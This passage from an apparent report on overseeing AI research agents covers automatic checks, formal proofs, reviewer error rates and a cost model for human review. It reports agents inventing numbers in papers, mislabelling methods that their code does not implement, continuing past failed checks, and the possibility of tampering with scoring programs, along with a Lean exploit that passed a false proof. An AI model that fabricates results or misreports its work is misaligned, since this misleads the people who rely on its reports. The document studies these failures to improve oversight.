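People then gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change the network's code more freely. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and 38% of the new ideas helped. The instructions changed at the same time, so the log isn't enough to tell which change was responsible. Later, on a much harder test, people demanded bolder ideas and suggested five directions. The agent tried versions of all five, but only two of its 18 experiments succeeded, and together they added 0.26 points.

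Some of this human help fixed a problem that people had created by telling the agent to keep a change only if it beat the best result so far. That rule rewards small, safe steps. Near the end, the agent wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small variation. It had recognised the problem but had no reason to act on its own advice. A better rule at the start might have worked as well as a person stepping in later.

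The single corrective input in the catalyst project removed eight of 25 results. Fei and colleagues set a limit on how far an adsorbed molecule could plausibly shift the energy that draws zinc to the surface. They treated results beyond it as invalid, assuming that the simulated surface had rearranged itself. A specialist can supply this kind of knowledge in one sentence, but a fixed limit may also exclude real effects. One value in the project's later tests of formate was −0.65 electronvolts, outside the limit of 0.5.

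Approvals are harder to assess because an AI had already found the answer at several of these points. People adopted a consistency rule that the AI auditor had proposed, confirmed that the agent should stop relying on a fast approximate model, and approved claims that the auditor had already corrected. Fei and colleagues list one software repair among the human corrections, but elsewhere say that MatHarness traced and fixed the fault itself. The log shows that people took part in these decisions, but not that the decisions would have been worse without them.

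In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't show that each contribution helped, because it counts a routine approval the same as the discovery of a serious error. Some contributions may have made the code worse. To find out, the company could let agents finish a random sample of changes alone and compare the defects, delays and later repairs with those of the other changes.

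### When a pair does worse than the better partner

None of the studies above compared a guided agent with its human guide working alone. A guided agent could do better than an unguided one but still do worse than its guide, or an expert's advice could worsen the work of an agent with more knowledge than the expert.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

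When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

Results also depended on the type of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose among given options, and slightly better when they created something, although that gain could be due to chance. Research includes tasks like both, such as choosing a hypothesis from a list and designing an experiment or drafting an argument. Few of the experiments involved creative work, and nearly all of them predate agents that can run a whole study, so the averages are a poor guide to how pairs would do with today's systems.

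Later work has found that people using an AI model can do worse than the model alone, or about as well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave members of the public medical scenarios to assess. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. This was partly because users often left out information the models needed. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found that doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

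## Which errors do research agents miss, and can automatic checks catch them?

How much a person can improve an agent's work depends on which errors the agent leaves in it. In the comparison of seven levels of human input, AutoResearchClaw wrote one paper with an easily overlooked error. All the numbers in it were real, but they couldn't be used to answer the paper's question.

Liu and colleagues report on an agent that wrote a paper about cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The agent had to find out which way of dividing the data works best for choosing a model when data is scarce. Working without guidance, it compared eight methods, and all eight had an average error of exactly zero with no variation. Real methods almost never agree so perfectly on small samples, so the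 experiment was almost certainly broken, but the agent wrote the paper anyway.

AutoResearchClaw has a strict automatic check on numbers. While the experiments run, software records every value they produce in a register that the writing agent can read but not change. A program then extracts each number from the finished draft and looks for a match in the register under the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or the results has no match, the program rejects the draft. The zeros passed this check because the experiment had produced them.

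Another check, designed to catch this fault, warned that the conditions were identical and the variance was zero, but the run continued. In this case the agent needed only a rule that this warning stops the run, not a better detector. Someone would still have to investigate each stop, since two methods can give the same result for good reasons, but that takes far less time than reviewing every experiment.

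### Invented, uninformative and mislabelled results

Liu and colleagues tested the number check by switching it off, again keeping the best of three unguided runs for each of ten topics. Three of the ten papers passed the automated quality threshold with the check on, and five passed with it off, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values that no experiment had measured. The average score hardly changed, at 5.62 with the check and 5.48 without, so the automated judge did not help tell invented numbers from real ones, while a simple comparison with the logs was much better at this.

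Unlike an invented number, the zeros were true, but they were uninformative. An experiment that returns zero whichever method is better doesn't change the odds, just like a mineral that is equally likely under two of Zoë's hypotheses. Comparing the results with the logs can't reveal this problem, because the logs contain the same zeros. One automatic check is to run the experiment on artificial data in which one method is known to be better. If the result is still zero, the experiment can't answer the question.

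Agents also mislabel results. Liu and colleagues tell their graders to read an agent's code instead of trusting its labels, because agents often claim to have used a method that the code doesn't implement. For example, some agents claimed to use Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates a neural network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it during prediction, but their code left every part switched on. The resulting numbers are real and may even differ between conditions, but they don't measure what the method named in the paper would. AI reviewers do most of this grading, so this check is largely automatic too, although reading code is less reliable than comparing numbers exactly.

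### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Fields differ greatly in how much a check costs and how much it settles. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Theoretical physics and machine learning fall somewhere in between. The costs here are rough:

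| Field | Usual check | Cost of one check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Seconds to hours of computing | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Program search | Score from a fixed test | Seconds to hours of computing | Whether the score measures anything useful |
| Theoretical physics | Second calculation | Up to a day or more of an expert's time | Whether both calculations share a mistake |
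| Machine learning | Rerunning the experiment | Hours to weeks of computing | Whether the experiment tests the hypothesis |
| Laboratory science | Repeating the experiment or measuring in another way | Days to months | Whether chance or a shared fault produced the result |

A typical problem in program search is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that the circles fit and add up their radii. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that raised the record from 2.635986 to 2.635999 for about $11. The check can confirm that the new packing is better, but not whether an improvement of five parts in a million is useful.

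Such a check works only if the agent can't tamper with it. In EurekAgent, the scoring program sits outside the agents' workspace, so they can submit solutions and receive scores but can't read or alter the program. If the problem looks ambiguous or broken during preparation, an agent can stop and ask a person before the system spends hours optimising for the wrong target. Xin and colleagues expect people to concentrate on choosing directions, defining good scores and checking whether results are valid.

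### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the most conclusive automatic check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A Lean proof has to include every step, even the obvious ones that a proof for human readers skips. A core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved.

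If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the person or AI that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest. Nobody has to read the proof's millions of lines. This is a far stronger guarantee than AutoResearchClaw's number check gives, because that check confirms only that a value appears in the logs, and the conclusion drawn from the value may still be wrong.

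The guarantee depends on using Lean properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a correct proof. They exploited a function that cuts out a piece of text. When given an absurdly distant position, the function returned nothing according to its logical definition, but its compiled version returned the whole text. This mismatch made it possible to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which wasn't in the kernel. The trick was also easy to expose, because Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, and the list for this proof included an extra axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler.

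A careful user checks that a Lean proof has no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Software can do both checks, and it can also run the proof through a second, independently written checker in case the first has a bug.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor. The review caught the error, but it took months of work by some of the few people able to check the proof.

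In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a theorem of Mazur's soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

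Organisation was a bigger obstacle than correctness. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to attempt next.

The agents also made mathematical mistakes. Other agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, one false lemma passed a review, but a second agent caught it by calculating an example that the reviewer had only argued about. Lean would not have accepted a proof of that lemma, so missing the mistake would have wasted work without making the final theorem wrong. An AI research agent that writes papers has no such protection, because nothing stops its later experiments from building on a false result.

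When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the team that the claim still needed to be rechecked independently. The platform had checked each theorem separately, so the team recompiled the whole collection and confirmed that the proofs weren't circular. A program also confirmed that the final statement matched the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib.

That last comparison removed most of the need for human judgement. The statement fits on one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can see that it matches what Fermat meant. The 29,500 theorems supporting it use much harder definitions, but a badly chosen one can't change the meaning of the final statement.

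### A proof that nobody had read in full

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists every one. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

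The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and forgotten assumptions, but 34 differences from the published record were substantial enough to need resolving. The most serious affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the team found a problem in a published argument and used a different one.

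According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the argument dated from 1986 and relied on a claim that has a counterexample. The team worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, on a new theorem to fill the gap, building on Solomon's 1976 work. The classification is true, but mathematicians had accepted a faulty argument for part of it for 40 years. They had also announced the whole proof as complete in 1983, when another part was missing, and didn't fill that gap until 2004.

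This fits the prediction that people add most when something unexpected appears. Millions of routine steps were checked without a human reader, and two people who knew the subject's history got involved when the argument turned out to be broken. This isn't strong evidence, because nobody tested whether the agents would have found a repair without them.

An earlier project made such referrals a formal rule. FormaTheoria, a system built mainly at Tsinghua University, had formalised four major theorems on the way to the classification by August 2026. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system pauses its automatic work and passes the question to a person when it meets doubtful material, including places where two standard sources define the same thing differently. Lean can check a proof that uses either definition, so it can't determine which one is right.

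### What people still judge in mathematics

A formal proof establishes exactly the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. Suppose an agent must prove that every number of a certain kind has some property, but it defines the kind so narrowly that no such numbers exist. The statement is then true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the result is worthless.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers that presented full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

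A paper can come with Lean code even if Lean hasn't checked its main result. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Xena estimates that in 38 of 290 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knows only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked the proof of the conjecture.

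People seem to be good at catching such mismatches. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) says that definitions and statements written by AI are more likely to express the wrong thing than those written by people, and that people tend to notice quickly. This is a practitioner's judgement from March 2026, so newer models may do better. The organisers of Lean's leaderboard for AI systems review each new problem before accepting it, while software verifies all the solutions. The problems are hard to check automatically, but each may be only a page long, whereas a solution may run to many thousands of lines.

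How much they have to read depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but stating the classification requires describing 16 infinite families of one type and 26 exceptional groups. A mistake in any of those descriptions would change the meaning of the theorem, so a human reader has to check them all.

Formal proofs can also differ from the written proofs that accompany them. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time, and found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written argument. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but the written argument could contain a mistake. It still needs a careful reader or a separate check, because anyone who wants to learn the method or use it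 on another problem will read the written version.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Mathematicians had decided that Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification were worth proving long before any agent started work. But when hundreds of new results arrive at once, few people have time to make that judgment. If an expert needed a week to understand each of OpenAI's 722 papers, the whole set would take one person about 14 years.

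In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that the release pollutes mathematics for this reason. On their view, a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and human attention is the scarce resource. This is a strong argument against treating a checked proof as the end of the work, but a weaker one against checking proofs by machine, since a reader who doesn't have to hunt for errors has more time to understand the ideas. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage. The Fermat proof shows part of the difficulty, as its code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

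### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for most of their calculations, so they check an answer against one that somebody else worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. The answers are numbers or expressions that a model can't guess or look up, and software compares each agent's answer with the expert's.

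OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with internet access, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so a difference of two or three problems could be luck.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had supplied those problems. In each case, the expert's solution contained a subtle error, and Astra's answer matched the corrected version.

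This is what we should expect when a model becomes more reliable than the people checking it. Suppose experts get 6% of solutions wrong and a model gets 2% wrong, that they err independently, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They would disagree on about 7.9% of problems, and the expert alone would be wrong in about three-quarters of those disagreements. If the model were wrong 30% of the time instead, the expert alone would be wrong in only about one disagreement in eight. These error rates are made up, but they show why a reviewer who automatically overrules the agent can help when the model is weak and do harm when it is strong.

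Chandra and colleagues sensibly re-examined the answers that differed from the key, but this would not have caught a mistake that Astra and an expert had both made. Although the answers were hard to reach by accident, Astra and the expert might have taken the same wrong formula from the literature. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

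Weaker agents made mistakes that an expert would spot easily. On a problem about a black hole in four dimensions, two of them used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them. One of the two also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Checking the first result before letting the agent continue would have caught the error.

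No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The problem involved some play on the wording, but Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers sometimes have to work from slightly imprecise information.

All 50 problems also came ready-made. In research, somebody first has to decide which question to ask and turn it into a calculation. If the calculation is too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues have the impression, which they say they can't quantify, that current agents aren't good at changing direction in this way, and that when asked to propose problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Even high scores on a benchmark of ready-made problems can't contradict these impressions.

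### The materials that were not new

It can be hard to establish even what a laboratory experiment has produced. A well-known dispute concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

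The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. Nobody had made these compounds before, so the expected patterns came from computer predictions of their structures.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the claimed successes and concluded that none was a new material. The errors came partly from poor automatic fitting of the X-ray patterns and partly from the predictions' assumption that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random. About two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

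The A-Lab's team accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but defended the lab's main achievement of planning and carrying out syntheses without people. Both sides could be right, since a robot can make its target material even if that material isn't new.

The check failed because it relied on the same assumption as the prediction it was testing, that the crystal was ordered. The pattern of a disordered crystal can look similar enough to pass. Repeating the synthesis would have produced the same pattern and the same wrong identification. The critics knew from experience which elements tend to mix, much as a geologist would have known that kaolinite can form in soil. A program could now test for disorder too, but only because people have pointed out the omission.

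### Accuracy by kind of claim

An overall accuracy figure can hide where an agent's errors are. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, reported a more useful breakdown for an AI research agent that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes a report in which each statement cites code or a paper. Independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate:

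| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines and interprets findings | 57.9% |

The agent was least accurate when it interpreted several findings together, which makes sense because those statements are the hardest to check. A scientist or a machine can rerun an analysis or look up a cited paper, but no single test settles whether several findings together support an interpretation. Interpretations are also often the statements a reader cares about most.

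The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 102 statements split three ways, and newer agents may well do better. Still, the breakdown suggests that if software has already rerun the code and confirmed the references, a reviewer with limited time can go straight to the interpretations, about two in five of which were wrong.

### Why noisy tests leave more to judgement

Even a well-designed laboratory test gives some wrong answers by chance. Suppose a tenth of an agent's hypotheses are true, and an experiment detects 80% of the true ones but gives a positive result for 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, it will confirm 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so only 64% of the apparent discoveries are real. By contrast, a proof checker used properly almost never accepts an invalid proof, so an agent can generate any number of candidate proofs and keep the ones that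 pass.

Repeating the experiment helps a great deal if the errors are independent. About 97% of the hypotheses that pass twice are true. But the second round requires another 125 experiments, each of which may take weeks, and it loses 16 of the 80 true discoveries. Somebody has to decide which results to repeat, based on how plausible each one is and how much it would matter, as well as on the data.

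Repeating an experiment is also much less useful when both runs share a fault, such as a contaminated chemical or the A-Lab's assumption about crystals. A different kind of measurement is then the better check, and choosing one requires some idea of what may have gone wrong. Zitnik imagines scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

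The choice of hypotheses matters more as agents produce more of them. If only 1% of the hypotheses were true instead of 10%, testing 1,000 of them in the same way would confirm eight true ones and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of the discoveries would be real. Discarding implausible hypotheses before testing can improve the results as much as a better instrument would. An agent with good scientific judgement could do this as well as a person, but the laboratory would be slow to learn how good that judgement was, because each check would require an expensive experiment.

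## When does overseeing an AI research agent mainly add cost?

A human reviewer can catch errors that automatic checks miss, but also spends time checking many steps that have no errors. A simple rule shows when review is worth the time.

Suppose an agent has finished a step, such as the plan for an experiment, and a person could review it before the agent goes on. Let *p* be the chance that the step is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong step passes. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer who sees an error with probability *d* reduces it to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. But the review takes time worth *c*, and the agent's wait costs *w*. The reviewer also rejects a good step with probability *f*, at a cost of *F* each time, which adds (1 − *p*)*fF*. Review pays if the loss it prevents is larger than these costs:

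p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × F

*L* should include only what catching the error would save, so it excludes the cost of redoing a step that the team would have to redo either way. The rule also uses averages, so ten losses of $1,000 count the same as one loss of $10,000, which suits a project that can absorb either.

### One review that pays and one that doesn't

The values in this table are illustrative. In one case the agent is about to start a $12,000 training run, and in the other a $40 trial run. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to review the large run and six minutes to review the small one. While the agent waits two and a half hours for the answer, an eight-GPU server sits idle, which costs about $70.

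| | Large training run | Small trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the step is wrong, *p* | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the reviewer sees it, *d* | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if it passes, *L* | $12,000 | $40 |
| **Expected saving, *pdL*** | **$600** | **$4** |
| Reviewer's time, *c* | $50 | $10 |
| Waiting, *w* | $70 | $70 |
| Rate of wrong rejections, *f* | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrong rejection, *F* | $1,000 | $40 |
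| **Total cost of review** | **$165** | **$81.60** |

Reviewing the large run gains $435 on average, while reviewing the small one loses about $78. The small run is twice as likely to be wrong, but a mistake there costs so little that the team should skip the review. Even a perfect reviewer who answered immediately would save only $8 on the small run, and the reviewer's work would cost $10.

Solving the rule for *p* gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

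p* = (c + w + fF) / (dL + fF)

For the large run, the review breaks even when 170/6,050, or 2.8%, of such plans are wrong. If the agent's error rate falls below that, the same review becomes a net cost. For the small run, the break-even rate is above 100%, so no error rate is high enough to justify the review.

### How the terms change

As agents improve, *p* falls, and the same reviewer becomes less useful. With the values above, slightly more than half of the plans the reviewer rejects for the large run are wrong. If *p* falls to 1%, only about one in eleven rejected plans is wrong.

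Even a low error rate per step can make an error likely over a whole project. If each of 1,000 steps has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 63%. If a person reviews the steps together, the agent waits once instead of 1,000 times, which favours a few checkpoints over constant approval. AutoResearchClaw's poor results when someone approved every stage are consistent with this.

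The drawback is that errors are harder to find in a large amount of finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise during the run. The rule partly supports this, because an early review prevents a larger loss by catching a mistake before the agent builds more work on it. But constant supervision multiplies *c*, so the argument is stronger for checking the data and code before the main experiment than for watching every command.

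*L* is small when the agent can undo its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of agent actions through the company's public API appeared irreversible. But *L* can still be large if nobody notices a reversible mistake for a week.

An agent that works twice as fast loses twice as much work during the same two-and-a-half-hour wait, whereas Curiosity lost a fixed number of hours per sol however good its software was. If the agent has other useful work to do while it waits, *w* may be close to zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough indication of the size of *w*. In auto mode, software approves or blocks each action by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. Business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than others, though some of that difference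 may exist because busier programmers are keener to avoid interruptions.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The easiest term to overestimate is *d*. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it affects what people notice and what advice they follow, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

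Anthropic measured *d* for one kind of error, a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

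Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a human reviewer after the software would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%.

These figures probably understate how careful people are with their own projects, since the testers had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better solution, but points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. The test also doesn't measure *f* for the software, because all its commands were dangerous.

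Users show a similar habit in practice, approving 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action. Most of the actions are presumably harmless, so this alone proves little. But the same population of users rejects 39% of the agent's plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. Plans give people something to disagree with and come up rarely enough for people to read them.

If a reviewer catches only 5% of errors, reviewing the $12,000 training run saves $60 on average. That is less than the $70 cost of the wait, even if approving takes a second and the reviewer never rejects good work. People may not catch flawed experiments at the same rate as dangerous commands, but the example shows that even a quick approval can cost money because of the wait.

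### Errors that look like success

Reviewers are much better at catching visible errors than hidden ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a check, and sometimes it contained a defect but passed all the checks. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

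This lowers *d*, because software can catch visible failures without a human, leaving people the silent errors. Simply rerunning the code doesn't expose errors like the one in the cross-validation study whose results were all exactly zero.

Better displays seem to save time without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent. Twelve people first supervised it through its ordinary log of actions. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error,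 they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the rule's terms, the display reduced *c* and barely changed *d*, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. After ten correct suggestions had established trust, 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education,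 adds that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check.

Even specialists can struggle to check the work of the best research agents. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help", and had OpenAI's model assemble two of the key claims from passages scattered across it. The proof has a Lean certificate, so confirming it doesn't depend on her. In a field without such a check, a less expert reviewer would have a low *d* and probably a high *f*.

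Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds this weakness throughout research on human oversight. Scientists who care about a result and have weeks to examine it may do better, but they may also do worse because nobody tells them there is an error to find.

### How many agents one person can oversee

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can keep working. It depends on how long an agent can be left alone, *N*, and how long each contact with it takes, *I*. In each cycle the agent works for *N* minutes and then occupies the person for *I* minutes. The person can fit (*N* + *I*)/*I* such contacts into one cycle, so

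fan-out = N/I + 1

Anthropic's usage data provides some values for *N*. In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. About one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If each contact takes five minutes, the fan-out is 1.15 for the typical stretch and 10 for the long one. One person could therefore barely keep up with one agent on short tasks but might run ten on long ones.

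Ten is an upper limit. If the person also needs five minutes to remember what each agent was doing, each contact takes ten minutes and the fan-out falls to 5.5. Requests from different agents can also overlap. If working and contact times are exponentially distributed with means of 45 and five minutes, a standard queueing formula shows that with ten agents, a request waits about ten minutes on average before the person starts on it. With five agents, the wait is under three minutes. Adding agents therefore raises *w* for all of them well before the person is fully occupied.

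A supervisor can always handle more agents by spending less time on each, but this lowers *d*. An agent may also work for longer than a person can safely ignore it, so many systems keep *N* short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

Automatic checks can let one person oversee more agents, because each agent needs attention less often and for less time. One researcher could direct the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean checked their proofs. If he had needed to read the code himself, he could not have kept up with even one agent.

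### What experienced users do

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action but keep supervising. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

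Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than humans interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 11% were for approval or confirmation.

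This pattern doesn't prove that the experienced users' method is better. They may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the tool probably leave before their 750th session. Claude itself classified the sessions. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for most individual and team subscribers, so a later survey might find a much smaller difference between new and experienced users. Programmers can also test an agent's work quickly, which scientists often can't.

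There is stronger evidence that people avoid frequent requests when they can. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A system that asks too often can therefore get less oversight than one that asks rarely. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, uses software to review only the actions that need judgement. The software blocks about 4% of those and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

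### Pausing only when the agent is unsure

If most steps don't need a human, the obvious solution is for the agent to pause only when it is likely to be wrong, as AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause does. The break-even error rate *p*\* is the level of doubt that should trigger a pause, and it is much lower for steps where a mistake would be serious than for steps where it would be minor.

Suppose 10 of 100 plans like the one for the $12,000 run are wrong, and the agent marks 20 as uncertain. If it tends to mark the plans that are wrong, those 20 might include eight of the 10. The error rate is then 40% among the marked plans and 2.5% among the other 80. Since the break-even rate is 2.8%, the team should review only the 20 marked plans, which means 80 fewer reviews than checking every plan.

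But if the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 20 marked plans will include only about two of the wrong ones. The other eight will go ahead without review and cost $12,000 each. In both cases the reviewer would see a manageable list of sensible questions, and couldn't tell from the list alone which case it was.

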